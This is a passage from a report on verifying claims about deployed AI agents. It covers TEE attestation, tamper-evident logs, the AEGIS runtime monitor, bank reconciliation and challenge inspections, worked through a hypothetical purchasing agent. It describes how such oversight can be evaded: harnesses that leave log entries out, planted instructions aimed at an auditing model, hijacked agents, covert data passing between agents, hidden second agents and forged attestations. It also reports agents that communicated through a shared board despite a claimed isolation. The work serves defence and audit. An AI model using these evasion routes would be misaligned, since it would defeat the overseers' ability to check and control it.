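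The researchers tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and an Amazon Nitro Enclave as the TEE. They also deployed it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. To test for tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. They didn't test attacks on the hardware. Because hashes and signatures are designed to reveal any change, the result mainly confirms that the researchers implemented the system correctly.

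The researchers found that the TEE increased response times by 34% on average, and by 25% to 38% depending on the task. A typical reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. These delays would be acceptable for a task such as an employee's laptop order.

The hourly cost rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192, because a Nitro Enclave keeps its whole software environment in memory and so needs a larger machine. A year of continuous running would cost about $1,680 instead of about $91, which a company selling to mid-sized businesses could afford.

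Jin and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 detected 54% of unsafe conversations, and only 59% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.56. The attestation would be equally valid for the unsafe conversations the guardrail missed.

The wrapper is another weak point. If the agent can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement, because the hardware measures the wrapper before the agent runs. The researchers suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other non-executable material. That would suit the purchasing agent, which needs a secret prompt but doesn't need to run its own code.

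In the Telegram version, the hash covered the reply but not the user's message, so a proof shows that the guardrail handled the reply "Yes, go ahead" without showing what the user had asked.

### Running the audit inside the TEE

If the control is itself secret, as OrderWatch is, the developer and auditor can agree on a test, run it on the secret material inside a TEE and release only the result instead of publishing the control.

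Imamura's design does this for source code, using two public programs. One compiles the secret source inside a TEE, and the other audits the same source inside a TEE. Each produces a signed report:

- Build report: source with hash h compiles to a program with measurement m.
- Audit report: source with hash h gave these results in these tests.

When the running server reports measurement m, the auditor can trace m to h, and h to the test results. The developer can keep both the source and the compiled program private. The tests can include security scans, fuzzing with random inputs, or a computer-checked proof that the code has some property. Imamura's prototype covered only the audit half, running a security scanner on a Python script inside SGX.

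The method also works for files that need no compiling, such as a configuration. The checking program that printed "PASS" or "FAIL" on a shared laptop could run in a TEE instead, and the attestation report would contain the answer and the file's commitment. The auditor would not have to worry that the developer had altered the laptop's software, because the report identifies the program that gave the answer. The developer could still read the program's source to confirm that it releases only one word.

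Imamura acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and show only the flattering ones. The auditor should therefore specify the test in advance and supply its random seed, so that rerunning the test gives the same result.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the auditor keep secrets too. The developer encrypts its model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test questions. A public program decrypts both, runs the test in a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what the test code can do) and publishes one overall score. When customers later use the model, they receive an attestation linking each reply to the model that received the score.

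The laptop check lets a developer tune its system to the test, and hidden questions make this much harder. An auditor could prepare 200 invoices, half of them fraudulent, and test OrderWatch on them without showing them to the developer. However, the developer would then be running test code it hasn't read, and a malicious auditor could write a test whose "score" was really one of the customers' price ceilings. Reducing the output to a pass or a fail limits that leak to one bit.

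The prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on ordinary processor cores. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of cores without it, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the cores alone and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a 21.7-fold overhead relative to the GPU, but that figure matches the cores without the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An auditor who tests the compressed version has to accept it as a stand-in for the one customers use.

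Two related projects measured what attestation adds when the work is already running in a TEE. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) used SGX to produce verifiable "property cards", short documents that record facts such as a model's accuracy or the make-up of its training data, and tested small classifiers. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models, using Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

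| Task | Without attestation | With attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a small classifier's accuracy (Duddu and colleagues) | 9.72 s | 9.75 s |
| One prediction by that classifier (Duddu and colleagues) | 0.75 ms | 30.4 ms |
| General-knowledge test of Llama-3.1-8B (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 7.73 min | 7.93 min |
| 50 questions to Llama-3.1-8B (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 227 s | 256 s |
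| One question to Llama-3.1-8B (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |

Attestation adds a roughly fixed amount of time, which is most of the running time of a short test but a trivial part of a long one. In the single-question run, signing the reports took under a second, and nearly all the other added time was spent on hashing, mostly of the 15-gigabyte model. A server that stays on can hash the model once at startup and reuse the result, as the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does.

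Duddu and colleagues also made signing faster. When the program starts, it creates a signing key inside the TEE and has the hardware attest to that key once. It then signs each result with the key. For the smallest classifier, this cut the added time per prediction from 29.7 milliseconds to 0.9. The purchasing agent could sign every payment this way without a noticeable delay.

### A language model that reads the secret code

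Some claims require judgment to check, such as the claim that the prompt does not steer customers towards suppliers that pay commission. An expert who reads the prompt will remember it, but a language model in a TEE can read it, answer a question about it and retain nothing after the machine shuts down. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) sketched this use early on, with a model that checks private code during attestation and gives users what the paper calls a "soft guarantee".

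Rowstron (2026) built a version of it in *Agentic Witnessing*. The owner of the secret files runs a public auditing program in a TEE. The outside party sends it questions, and the program uses a language model to search and read the files. It can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Both sides sign a running hash of every file request and answer, so neither can later change the record. Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private and asking, for example, whether it implemented the method in the paper. The tests included mismatched code as a control, and Rowstron reports that the system distinguished it from the matching code.

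With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session. That is far too little to reconstruct a long prompt or a 256-bit key, but 17 yes-or-no questions are enough to find both the approval threshold and OrderWatch's cut-off. To protect small secrets like these, the developer would also need to approve the questions or keep the settings file out of the model's reach.

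A dishonest developer can try to influence the model by planting instructions in the files, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that the system can't prevent this, because the model has to read the files to do its job. The system relies on the signed record to expose the planted instructions afterwards. But only the developer can decrypt the detailed record, so the auditor would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to find them. This defence therefore works best where fraud law is effective.

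The prototype also used an outside model to read the secret files, because the strongest models weren't available inside the TEE. The auditor still saw only one-word answers, but the model's provider could see parts of the files. Rowstron expects TEE-capable GPUs to solve this. Until then, keeping the files inside the TEE means using a weaker model.

### OrderWatch in a TEE

The purchasing agent's developer could combine a public wrapper with a private audit. The wrapper would contain the $500 limit, the list of four tools, and the code that sends each action to OrderWatch and waits for a score. The prompt, the stricter $350 threshold, and OrderWatch would stay in secret files that the wrapper loads and hashes.

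A separate audit in a TEE would test OrderWatch on the auditor's hidden invoices and, if it passed, publish the result with OrderWatch's hash. If the wrapper reports the same hash, the auditor can conclude that the wrapper sent every action it handled to a monitor that had passed the test. This supports all three claims for the wrapped agent without giving a fraudster a copy of OrderWatch to practise on. A pass doesn't show that OrderWatch will recognise kinds of fraud that the test left out.

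The language model is one of several components that run outside the TEE. If the agent calls vendor-model-4.2 over the internet, the wrapper can check that it has reached the vendor's server, but not which model the vendor used. This hardly matters for the three claims unless OrderWatch also relies on an outside model. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, the wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through an outside service. The attestation showed that the wrapper requested a safety verdict, but it didn't cover the model that produced the verdict. If OrderWatch's model were hosted the same way, the provider could replace it without changing any hash in the report.

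*VET Your Agent* concludes that no single method of proof, including TEEs, is enough for agents that call outside models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* puts the relay that forwards such calls inside a TEE. The relay's users can then verify what code handles their messages, though they still have to trust the model provider.

Tools have a similar limit. `compare_quotes` can show that a price came from a particular supplier's website. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted computer can establish where data came from but not whether it is right. Once `place_order` has sent an order, the supplier's system controls what happens next. The TEE can check the finance manager's digital signature on an approval, but not whether the manager read the invoice.

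More seriously, the developer could leave the attested agent running for the auditor and make payments with an ordinary program that holds the same card details. To prevent this, the wrapper could create its payment key inside the TEE, and the bank could refuse any payment not signed with that key. The developer would then have no copy of the key to give to a second program. This requires the bank's cooperation, and it fails if the developer has another account.

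Restarts can also defeat rules that depend on earlier payments. A rule that treats same-day payments to one supplier as a single payment requires the wrapper to remember the day's total, but the enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used start with empty memory and have no permanent storage. A developer that controls the server could let the agent spend $300, restart it, and let it spend $300 again. To prevent this, the wrapper would have to keep the total somewhere the developer can't reset it, such as with the bank.

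### Chip makers, cloud operators and locked doors

An attestation replaces trust in the developer's word with trust in the chip's manufacturer. The auditor has to trust that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA designed the chip correctly, protected the keys that certify it, and certified only genuine chips. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) describes differences in how Intel and AMD manage their signing keys, but both companies' certificate chains end with a certificate that the manufacturer controls. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon designs the system, runs the data centre and signs the attestations, so the auditor relies on one company for all three.

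Most buyers of the purchasing agent already trust these companies with their data, but rival states may not. The three chip makers are American, so a Chinese inspector could reasonably ask whether the US government could obtain a signing key.

Cloud customers mostly use TEEs to protect their data from the company that owns the machine. An auditor of deployment claims worries instead that the developer being audited may own the machine and have years to tamper with it in private.

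*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that required someone to install a small device inside the server, next to its memory. According to Imamura, the equipment for TEE.fail cost under a thousand dollars and could extract the keys used to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can forge a report that the approved wrapper is running when the server is running something else. The signature would be valid, and the auditor's checks would all succeed.

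*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack, which used only software to extract a root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips, an older generation. A locked data centre offers less protection against attacks that need no physical access, so an auditor should also specify which chips are acceptable.

Chip makers have only partly closed these gaps. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that AMD has introduced mitigations for some aspects of the attacks on memory. *TEE Anchor* says that fixing a main cause of the 2025 attacks requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, which a software update can't provide. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already called for threat models to include attackers with physical access, but the usual one for TEEs leaves them out. Chantasantitam and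 colleagues, for example, verified their protocol with an automated prover, but the proof assumes that the hardware is sound and doesn't cover physical attacks or leaks through side channels such as timing.

When a chip maker can repair a flaw, it issues an update and revokes its approval of the old version. Reports from the old version then fail verification, and the developer has to run its audits again. Restoring trust in past reports is harder, because someone who extracts a key in June could forge a report dated March. Publishing each report in a public log as soon as the TEE produces it would help, because a forger can't add an entry to March's log in June. Schnabl and colleagues already use such a log for audit results.

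Imamura advises running the TEE on the premises of a neutral party with no reason to cheat either side, and he considers large cloud companies natural candidates because their data centres are closely guarded and customers normally can't get physical access to the servers. The auditor must also know that the machine is in such a data centre, since a genuine chip would produce a valid signature on the developer's own premises too. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding assurance about the data centre to the attestation. Neutral custody is reasonable for a commercial audit, but two rival governments would first have to agree on whose data centre to use.

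Using chips from more than one maker makes forgery harder. The developer could run the configuration check on both Intel and AMD hardware, and the auditor could require both reports, so a cheat would have to break both kinds of chip. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, because the secret file is then on two machines and a flaw in either could expose it. This matters little when the developer runs the check on its own premises, since it already has the file.

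### What developers can rent

The hardware is easy to obtain. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) reports that Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services offer confidential virtual machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, and that Azure and Google Cloud also offer them with Intel's TDX. Amazon also offers Nitro Enclaves. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that Google Cloud and Azure support GPUs with TEEs, which a developer needs to run a large model at a reasonable speed.

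A developer who rents such a machine has to install an open-weight model, publish or audit the surrounding software, and build the attestation system. This differs from buying attested inference, in which the model's provider attests to the model and software behind each answer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple's devices, is closer to a finished service. Schnabl and colleagues cite it as a precedent for letting outsiders inspect the exact software that a TEE runs. But it serves Apple's own features, so the purchasing agent's developer couldn't use it to attest to vendor-model-4.2.

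Zhou wrote in March 2026 that models sold over the internet still usually had no TEE available. Anthropic published research on confidential inference with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025, but a research report doesn't give customers an attestation to check. A developer that depends on a leading closed model can put its wrapper, approval rule and tool list in a TEE today, but the model itself will usually remain outside.

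## Evidence of what agents do and of agents left undeclared

An attestation identifies the program that a server loaded. The auditor still has to find out what that program did during March, and whether the developer runs other agents on servers it never mentioned. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the difference between attesting to an environment and attesting to behaviour as a defining open problem in managing agents' identities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a claim of isolation that failed in operation, because the OpenAI agents had been communicating through a shared message board.

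### From a tool call to a log entry

Most evidence of conduct starts as a log entry. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a $480 toner invoice:

1. The language model asks for `pay_invoice`, with an amount and a payee.
2. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent and calls tools for it, sends the payment.
3. The harness writes an entry with an ID, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the tool's input and output.
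4. It adds the hash of the previous entry and signs the result.
5. Every hour, it sends the newest hash to an outsider, who keeps it as a checkpoint.

Without the checkpoints, the developer could recompute and re-sign the whole chain. Even with them, it has up to an hour to rewrite or delete the latest entries.

The signature has to cover every field that matters. Basu's tool receipts also record how many results a tool returned and a few facts from its output. Basu intends the signature to protect the result count, but the published formula includes only the ID, tool name, two hashes and time. Someone could therefore change the count without invalidating the signature, and an auditor would need the original output to detect the change.

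A log entry can also contain too little detail to settle a claim. Zhao points out that a September 2026 internet draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit log, including the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. A log that met this minimum could show that the agent called `pay_invoice` without showing how much it paid or to whom. The EU AI Act's logging article doesn't specify which records settle a claim, and a July 2026 amendment postponed the logging duty to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses.

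### What can go missing before the signature

A dishonest developer does not need to alter a signed log if it can program the harness to leave entries out. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs they made the harness omit one of the model's replies, and in another 14 add a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified all 28 times because it protects only what the harness puts into it.

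Logs can also be incomplete when no one intends to hide anything. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In a set of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness rejected a call's details. The rejected calls never ran, so a strict log of actions might reasonably exclude them, but an auditor would want to know that the purchasing agent had tried to pay $5,000 and that only the harness had stopped it.

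Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and asked three language models whether each log was genuine. Two of the models flagged 49% of the altered logs. The third flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, caught 37%.

Zhao proves that no reader can close this gap using the developer's log alone. Two versions of March could have identical logs even if the agent made only approved payments in one and also made an unapproved payment in the other that the harness never logged. Any rule based only on the log must produce the same result for both months, so it cannot safely confirm the claim.

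One unapproved payment refutes the claim, provided the approval log is complete. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. If a server failure destroys the approvals for one afternoon, a payment from that afternoon is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing. This is fair to an honest developer, but a dishonest one could deliberately delete the approvals for any period it wanted to hide. The parties should agree in advance on a penalty for missing records, as they would for a commitment that the developer refuses to open.

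### Signatures that an outsider can check

Some signatures, like those on Basu's receipts, are useful only to the company that made them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared what four large vendors documented in May 2026:

| Vendor | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signs blocks of Claude's reasoning |
| Google | Signs Gemini 3's reasoning and tool requests |
| OpenAI | Checks the structure of tool calls but doesn't sign them |
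| AWS Bedrock | Keeps audit logs but doesn't sign each call |

Anthropic and Google sign the material so that their own servers can recognise it when a customer's software sends it back with the next request. Gemini 3 Pro rejects that request if a required signature is missing. Ansari counts this kind of signing as deployable today, but notes that vendors have not deployed the stronger form, which third parties could verify. An auditor who held a signed tool request from Gemini would have to ask Google whether it was genuine. If the request was for a payment, even a signature that anyone could check would show only that the model made the request, and the auditor would still need the bank to confirm that the money moved.

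Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building or running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software itself. Three kept an append-only log, but the same software that runs the agent also writes the log. The other thirteen had no such log. *The Agent Record* (2026), an internet draft from August, reaches a similar conclusion about deployed standards and proposes logs that outside witnesses countersign.

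### A second record of the same events

An omission from a log can be detected if someone else has recorded the same event. Dai and colleagues kept a second record, called a ledger, outside the harness. It captured every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared the ledger with the log. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log had been invented or altered.

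With the comparison rules fixed before the runs began, the method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An attacker given the rules found one way to evade detection, copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and this worked in all 35 attempts. The researchers then changed the rules so that each recorded sentence could match only once, and all 50 of the attacker's attempts failed. The stricter rule falsely flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one agent.

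Recording the model's messages isn't enough if the harness gives false information to the model too. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any "failed" software test results to "passed" before they reached the model or the log. The ledger's messages therefore contained the false results, but its process record included each test's exit code. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs with a failed test to hide. Similarly, a purchasing harness could falsely report to its model that the finance manager had approved an order, and the auditor would need the approval server's own log to detect this.

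Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest, but in an audit the developer may run it. The model vendor's own copies of the calls offer a partial remedy. The researchers retrieved these copies for 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. The vendor of vendor-model-4.2 could give the auditor hashes of its copies, and the auditor could then check the developer's log without reading any prompts. This check would cover only what passed between the harness and that vendor.

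For payments, the best evidence comes from the organisation that receives the request. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The purchasing agent's bank would issue a receipt for each payment, and the developer couldn't forge one without the bank's key. Making a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop. The test used a simulated public log, so it left out network delays.

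Each receipt publicly shows which service signed it and an identifier derived from the agent's access token. A competitor that learned the identifier could count the agent's payments without reading them. The public log could also return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests scanning the whole log, publishing each receipt in several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. An agent that avoids services that issue receipts leaves no receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Banks already produce a cruder version of the same evidence in ordinary statements.

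### Sampling without reading customers' orders

The log contains customers' suppliers, prices and employees' names, most of which the auditor doesn't need. If the developer has committed to each field separately, the auditor can draw entries at random and ask to see only the time, the tool and the policy version, while the payee and amount stay hidden. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that the amount is at most $500, or that a finance manager signed an earlier approval for the same amount and payee. The proof also has to cover that day's other payments to the same supplier, because claim 1 applies to the day's combined total.

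Some claims concern what an agent wrote, such as its messages to suppliers. An auditor can test whether the declared model wrote a message by running the recorded prompt again and comparing the new message with the original, but the auditor must read the prompt and have access to the same model version. Zhou's zero-knowledge proof of the comparison keeps these texts private, but it doesn't cover the model's computation, so the auditor needs other evidence that the new message came from the model.

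An auditor who samples entries from the log can't select a payment that is missing from it, however large the sample. To test for missing payments, the auditor has to start from the bank's list and look for each payment in the log. Checking log entries against the bank's list tests for invented entries instead.

### Monitoring behaviour on a shared computer

The operator of a computer can watch whether an agent stays within agreed limits as it runs, instead of checking a log afterwards. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built AEGIS to do this on the large shared clusters that scientists use. It addresses the danger that hidden instructions in a file or a tool's output will hijack an agent with legitimate access. Two other projects share the name. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that an agent's actions follow a policy, and Gopalakrishna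 lists it as simulated. *Auditable Agents* describes a firewall called Aegis that signs and chains a record of each tool call.

In Li and colleagues' system, each agent has a constraint profile that specifies which files and network addresses it may use, how much data it may send, which tools it may run, its time and memory limits, and whether it may share data with other agents. A profile for the purchasing agent might let it read its prompt folder, contact the bank and 40 suppliers, send two megabytes an hour, and start no other programs. A person can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model draft it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to a particular job on the cluster, so that nobody can substitute a looser one.

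A monitor in each machine's operating system records when the agent opens files, makes connections or starts programs. Once a second, it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file and another reading it soon afterwards, which may mean they are passing data covertly. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or stop it and revoke its credentials.

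Li and colleagues tested four attacks. Three hijacked an agent through a shared data file, a temporary folder or a compromised tool, and the fourth used two agents working together. In controlled tests, the constraints and the comparison between agents caught three of the four. Adding "signatures", which here means text patterns from known attacks and not digital signatures, caught all four. Removing the limits on data volume, the check for sensitive files or the comparison between agents also let one attack through, and a profile that restricted only file paths caught none. With only four attacks, these results are weak evidence of how AEGIS would do against new ones.

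AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions in six workflows. If the actions were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. In live trials, AEGIS detected each attack all three times, typically within half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had usually left the machine, which is enough to carry the purchasing agent's $350 threshold, OrderWatch's cut-off and several price ceilings.

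For the purchasing agent, AEGIS would provide some evidence about claim 2, because an unlisted tool might start a new program or contact a new address. It would provide none about claim 1, because the connection to the bank is encrypted. The monitor can detect the connection but can't distinguish a $400 payment from a $4,000 one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that any gap in the profile leaves a gap in the protection.

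AEGIS also assumes that the operating system, the monitor and the cluster's scheduling software can be trusted, and the cluster's operator controls all three. This assumption works well when a university hosts an outside company's agent. If a developer runs AEGIS on its own machines, the party under audit produces the evidence, so the customer or a cloud company would have to operate it instead.

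### Checking March against the bank

The purchasing agent's payments leave a record that the developer doesn't write. In this hypothetical check, one customer's bank exports and signs a list of every debit from the account the agent uses, including the total count. The customer keeps the log of approvals on its own server. The auditor matches the bank's list against the agent's log by reference number, amount and payee.

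| Result of the comparison | Bank debits | Log entries |
|---|---|---|
| In both records | 407 | 407 |
| Bank fees | 2 | 0 |
| Payment that an employee made by hand | 1 | 0 |
| Unexplained payments | 2 | 0 |
| Payment that the bank declined | 0 | 1 |
| Payment that cleared on 1 April | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 412 | 409 |

Most of the differences are harmless, but the auditor should not take the developer's word for that. The developer could claim that an employee made any payment the agent failed to log, so the customer has to confirm that the payment was made by hand.

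The auditor then totals the 407 matched payments by supplier and day, and 38 of the totals exceed $500. For 36 of these, the approval server has an earlier approval for the right amount and payee. In one of the other two cases, the finance manager approved $620, the supplier added a delivery charge, and the agent paid $680. In the other, the agent paid one supplier $300 three times on 12 March without any approval.

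Claim 1 is therefore false for March. The developer may not have cheated, since the configuration requires approval only for a single payment above $350, and each payment was $300. The same file would have passed the laptop check, the zero-knowledge proof and the TEE attestation. The claim is false because the rule in the file applies to each payment separately, while the claim covers their total.

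The two unexplained payments, of $460 and $470, went to one supplier a minute apart at two in the morning. If the purchasing agent made them, claim 3 is false too, because the agent didn't log every action. If another program made them, the developer or the customer may have an undeclared agent. The bank can tell which program made them only if each program uses its own login. If they share one, the auditor has to record the question as undecidable.

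An auditor who sampled 59 of the 412 bank debits would probably have missed this pair, with about a 27% chance of drawing at least one of the two. A computer can match all 412 in under a second, so the auditor should sample only the work that needs a person, such as reading invoices.

The auditor doesn't have to see whom the customer pays. The bank and the developer can replace each payment's details with a keyed hash, made with a secret key that the auditor doesn't hold. Equal payments then produce equal hashes, and the auditor asks for details only where the hashes differ. Adding up amounts and comparing them with $500 requires the real figures, so a program in a TEE could do this and release only the exceptions.

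### Requiring credentials for payments and data

A reconciliation finds an undeclared agent only after the agent has spent money. The bank and the customer could instead refuse access to any program without an approved credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs their own identities. An issuing service checks certain properties of a program, then gives it a certificate that soon expires. If the payment system accepted only these certificates, a forgotten pilot would stop working when its last certificate expired. The issuing service's records would also give the auditor a list of every program that could pay.

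Older means of access have to be shut off at the same time, because a pilot that holds a company card number or an employee's password doesn't need a certificate. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human accounts in companies, which found 144 of them for every human account. At that ratio, a company with 200 employees would have 28,800 to review, most of them belonging to ordinary software. It makes sense to start with the few that can move money or read customers' data.

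A certificate also covers only the program, not what the program will do next. An undeclared agent could send its orders through the declared one, and the bank would receive only requests with a valid certificate. An agent that never touches payments or protected data, such as one that emails suppliers for quotes, could run without any certificate.

### Searching several outsiders' records

Agents that don't spend money still leave records at other companies. A cloud provider bills for the machines they run on, and a model vendor bills for the calls they make. Comparing the two sets of records can suggest how many agents are missing from both. Suppose the cloud bills point to 40 agents and the vendor's bills to 30, with 24 on both lists. The cloud list then includes 24 of the vendor's 30, or 80%. If it includes the same share of all agents, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together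 contain 46, so about four would be missing from both.

This method, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake, assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. That may be roughly true of forgotten pilot projects. But a developer that wants to hide an agent will run an openly available model on its own hardware and pay from an account at another bank, which keeps the agent off every list and makes the estimate too low.

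### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, even if that state has not declared the site. The inspected state may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and it can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps partly because an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

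Twelve hours is short notice for a chemical plant inspection, but a developer can easily delete a program in that time. An auditor who suspects a second purchasing agent should therefore secure the outside records before telling the developer anything. The bank can preserve its login records for the two night-time payments, and the cloud provider can keep a copy of the machine that sent them. Both would need a contract or court order allowing this. The auditor should ask the developer to open the machine only after securing these records. An unexpected visit without a lead is much less likely to succeed, because the auditor would not know which of thousands of accounts to examine.

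Challenge inspections also need a limit, since a competitor or a hostile government could make repeated accusations to gain access to proprietary information. The parties could allow a fixed number each year and require some evidence for each, such as a payment that matches no log entry.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an agent that appears in no record the auditor can obtain. The chance that at least one of them reports it depends heavily on how many people know. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of a report is 64% when 20 people know but only about 10% when two do. The alleged deception at Nate involved hundreds of contractors, whereas one engineer can run a hidden purchasing agent alone. Whistleblowing is therefore weaker protection against small deployments than against large ones.

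The law protects some potential whistleblowers, for example through the trade-secret immunity for confidential reports to officials. California's SB 53 also protects certain staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but not those who report an undeclared agent that poses no such risk, such as one that orders office supplies. A customer could fill this gap with a contract that requires the developer to tell its staff how to reach the auditor and forbids retaliation against anyone who does.

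A report from an employee can be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof. It is most useful when it includes details the auditor can check, such as an account number, a server or a date. Employees won't report pilots that everyone has forgotten, so the auditor has to rely on bills and bank statements to find them.

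## Combining the methods against different kinds of dishonesty

Each method leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals | Whom the parties trust | If that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review | The claim held for whatever the reviewer saw | Everything shown, but only to the reviewer | The reviewer, and the developer to show the real system | A false claim passes, or secrets leak |
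| Commitment | The data have not changed since a certain date | Nothing until the developer opens it | The experts who vetted the hash function | The developer can substitute another file |
| Information barrier | The loaded data pass an agreed test | One answer per check, which adds up over many questions | Whoever last had the equipment alone | The device leaks, or passes everything |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | An item matches a reference | Nothing after a match, part of the design after a mismatch | Whoever vouched for the reference | Identical fakes pass |
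| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed file obeys a rule | Only that fact | Whoever wrote the circuit and ran any secret setup | The developer can "prove" something false |
| TEE attestation | A server loaded a particular program | The program's hash | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine | The developer can forge reports |
| Outside records | What the agent paid or sent | Transaction details, unless the parties mask them | The bank or other record keeper | Missing payments stay missing |

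Only the outside records show what the agent did, and they cover only the accounts the auditor knows about. No method in the table establishes that the auditor knows about every account. The number of methods an auditor needs depends on what the developer is prepared to do to deceive them.

### Four developers

A careless developer makes mistakes but doesn't hide them. For example, an engineer might raise the purchasing agent's threshold to $5,000 for a test and forget to restore it, or a pilot might keep running after its owner changes jobs. Two easy checks catch most of these mistakes: running the pass-or-fail program at every configuration change, and comparing records with the bank's list every month. The developer can run both itself, since it has no reason to forge the results. Jin and colleagues designed their attested guardrail for negligent developers as well as malicious ones. Attestation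 would expose a misconfigured guardrail, but if the developer is only careless, a hash comparison on an ordinary server would also expose it.

A commercially tempted developer skips work where it expects nobody to check, but does not forge records. Suppose each OrderWatch screening costs money, and the developer skips it for the 5% of actions it considers safest, which makes Claim 3 false. If this saves $50,000 and getting caught would cost $500,000, cheating loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10%. An auditor who draws three actions at random has a 14% chance of finding at least one without a score. Finding none would be weak evidence that the claim is true, but the 14% risk should be enough to deter this developer, provided that the auditor draws the actions after the developer has committed to the log.

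A developer determined to deceive will forge the log, replace OrderWatch with an empty program, and pay through a second program that uses the same card. Such a developer can pass any check that relies on files it wrote. The auditor needs evidence from sources that the developer doesn't control: an attested wrapper in someone else's data centre, a bank that accepts only payments signed with the wrapper's key, and test invoices that the developer hasn't seen. These methods cover each other's gaps. The bank blocks payments from a second program, and the wrapper's code shows whether OrderWatch screened an order, which the bank can't determine. The developer's best remaining option is to use an account at a bank that the auditor doesn't know about.

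A state-backed developer can defeat even this combination, because the outsiders may no longer be independent of the state. A government can order a bank to omit payments, a data centre to admit technicians or a chip maker to certify a false key, and it can threaten employees who talk. A state with authority over both the bank and the chip maker could compromise them quickly, while an ordinary company would have to corrupt each one separately.

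### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Ansari reached a similar conclusion about states in September 2026, after rating twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, from token counting to emergency shut-offs. Fifteen are "currently deployable", two are near-term (roughly two to three years away), two need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. The top rating means that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production. It does not mean that an auditor could rely on the mechanism against someone trying to cheat.

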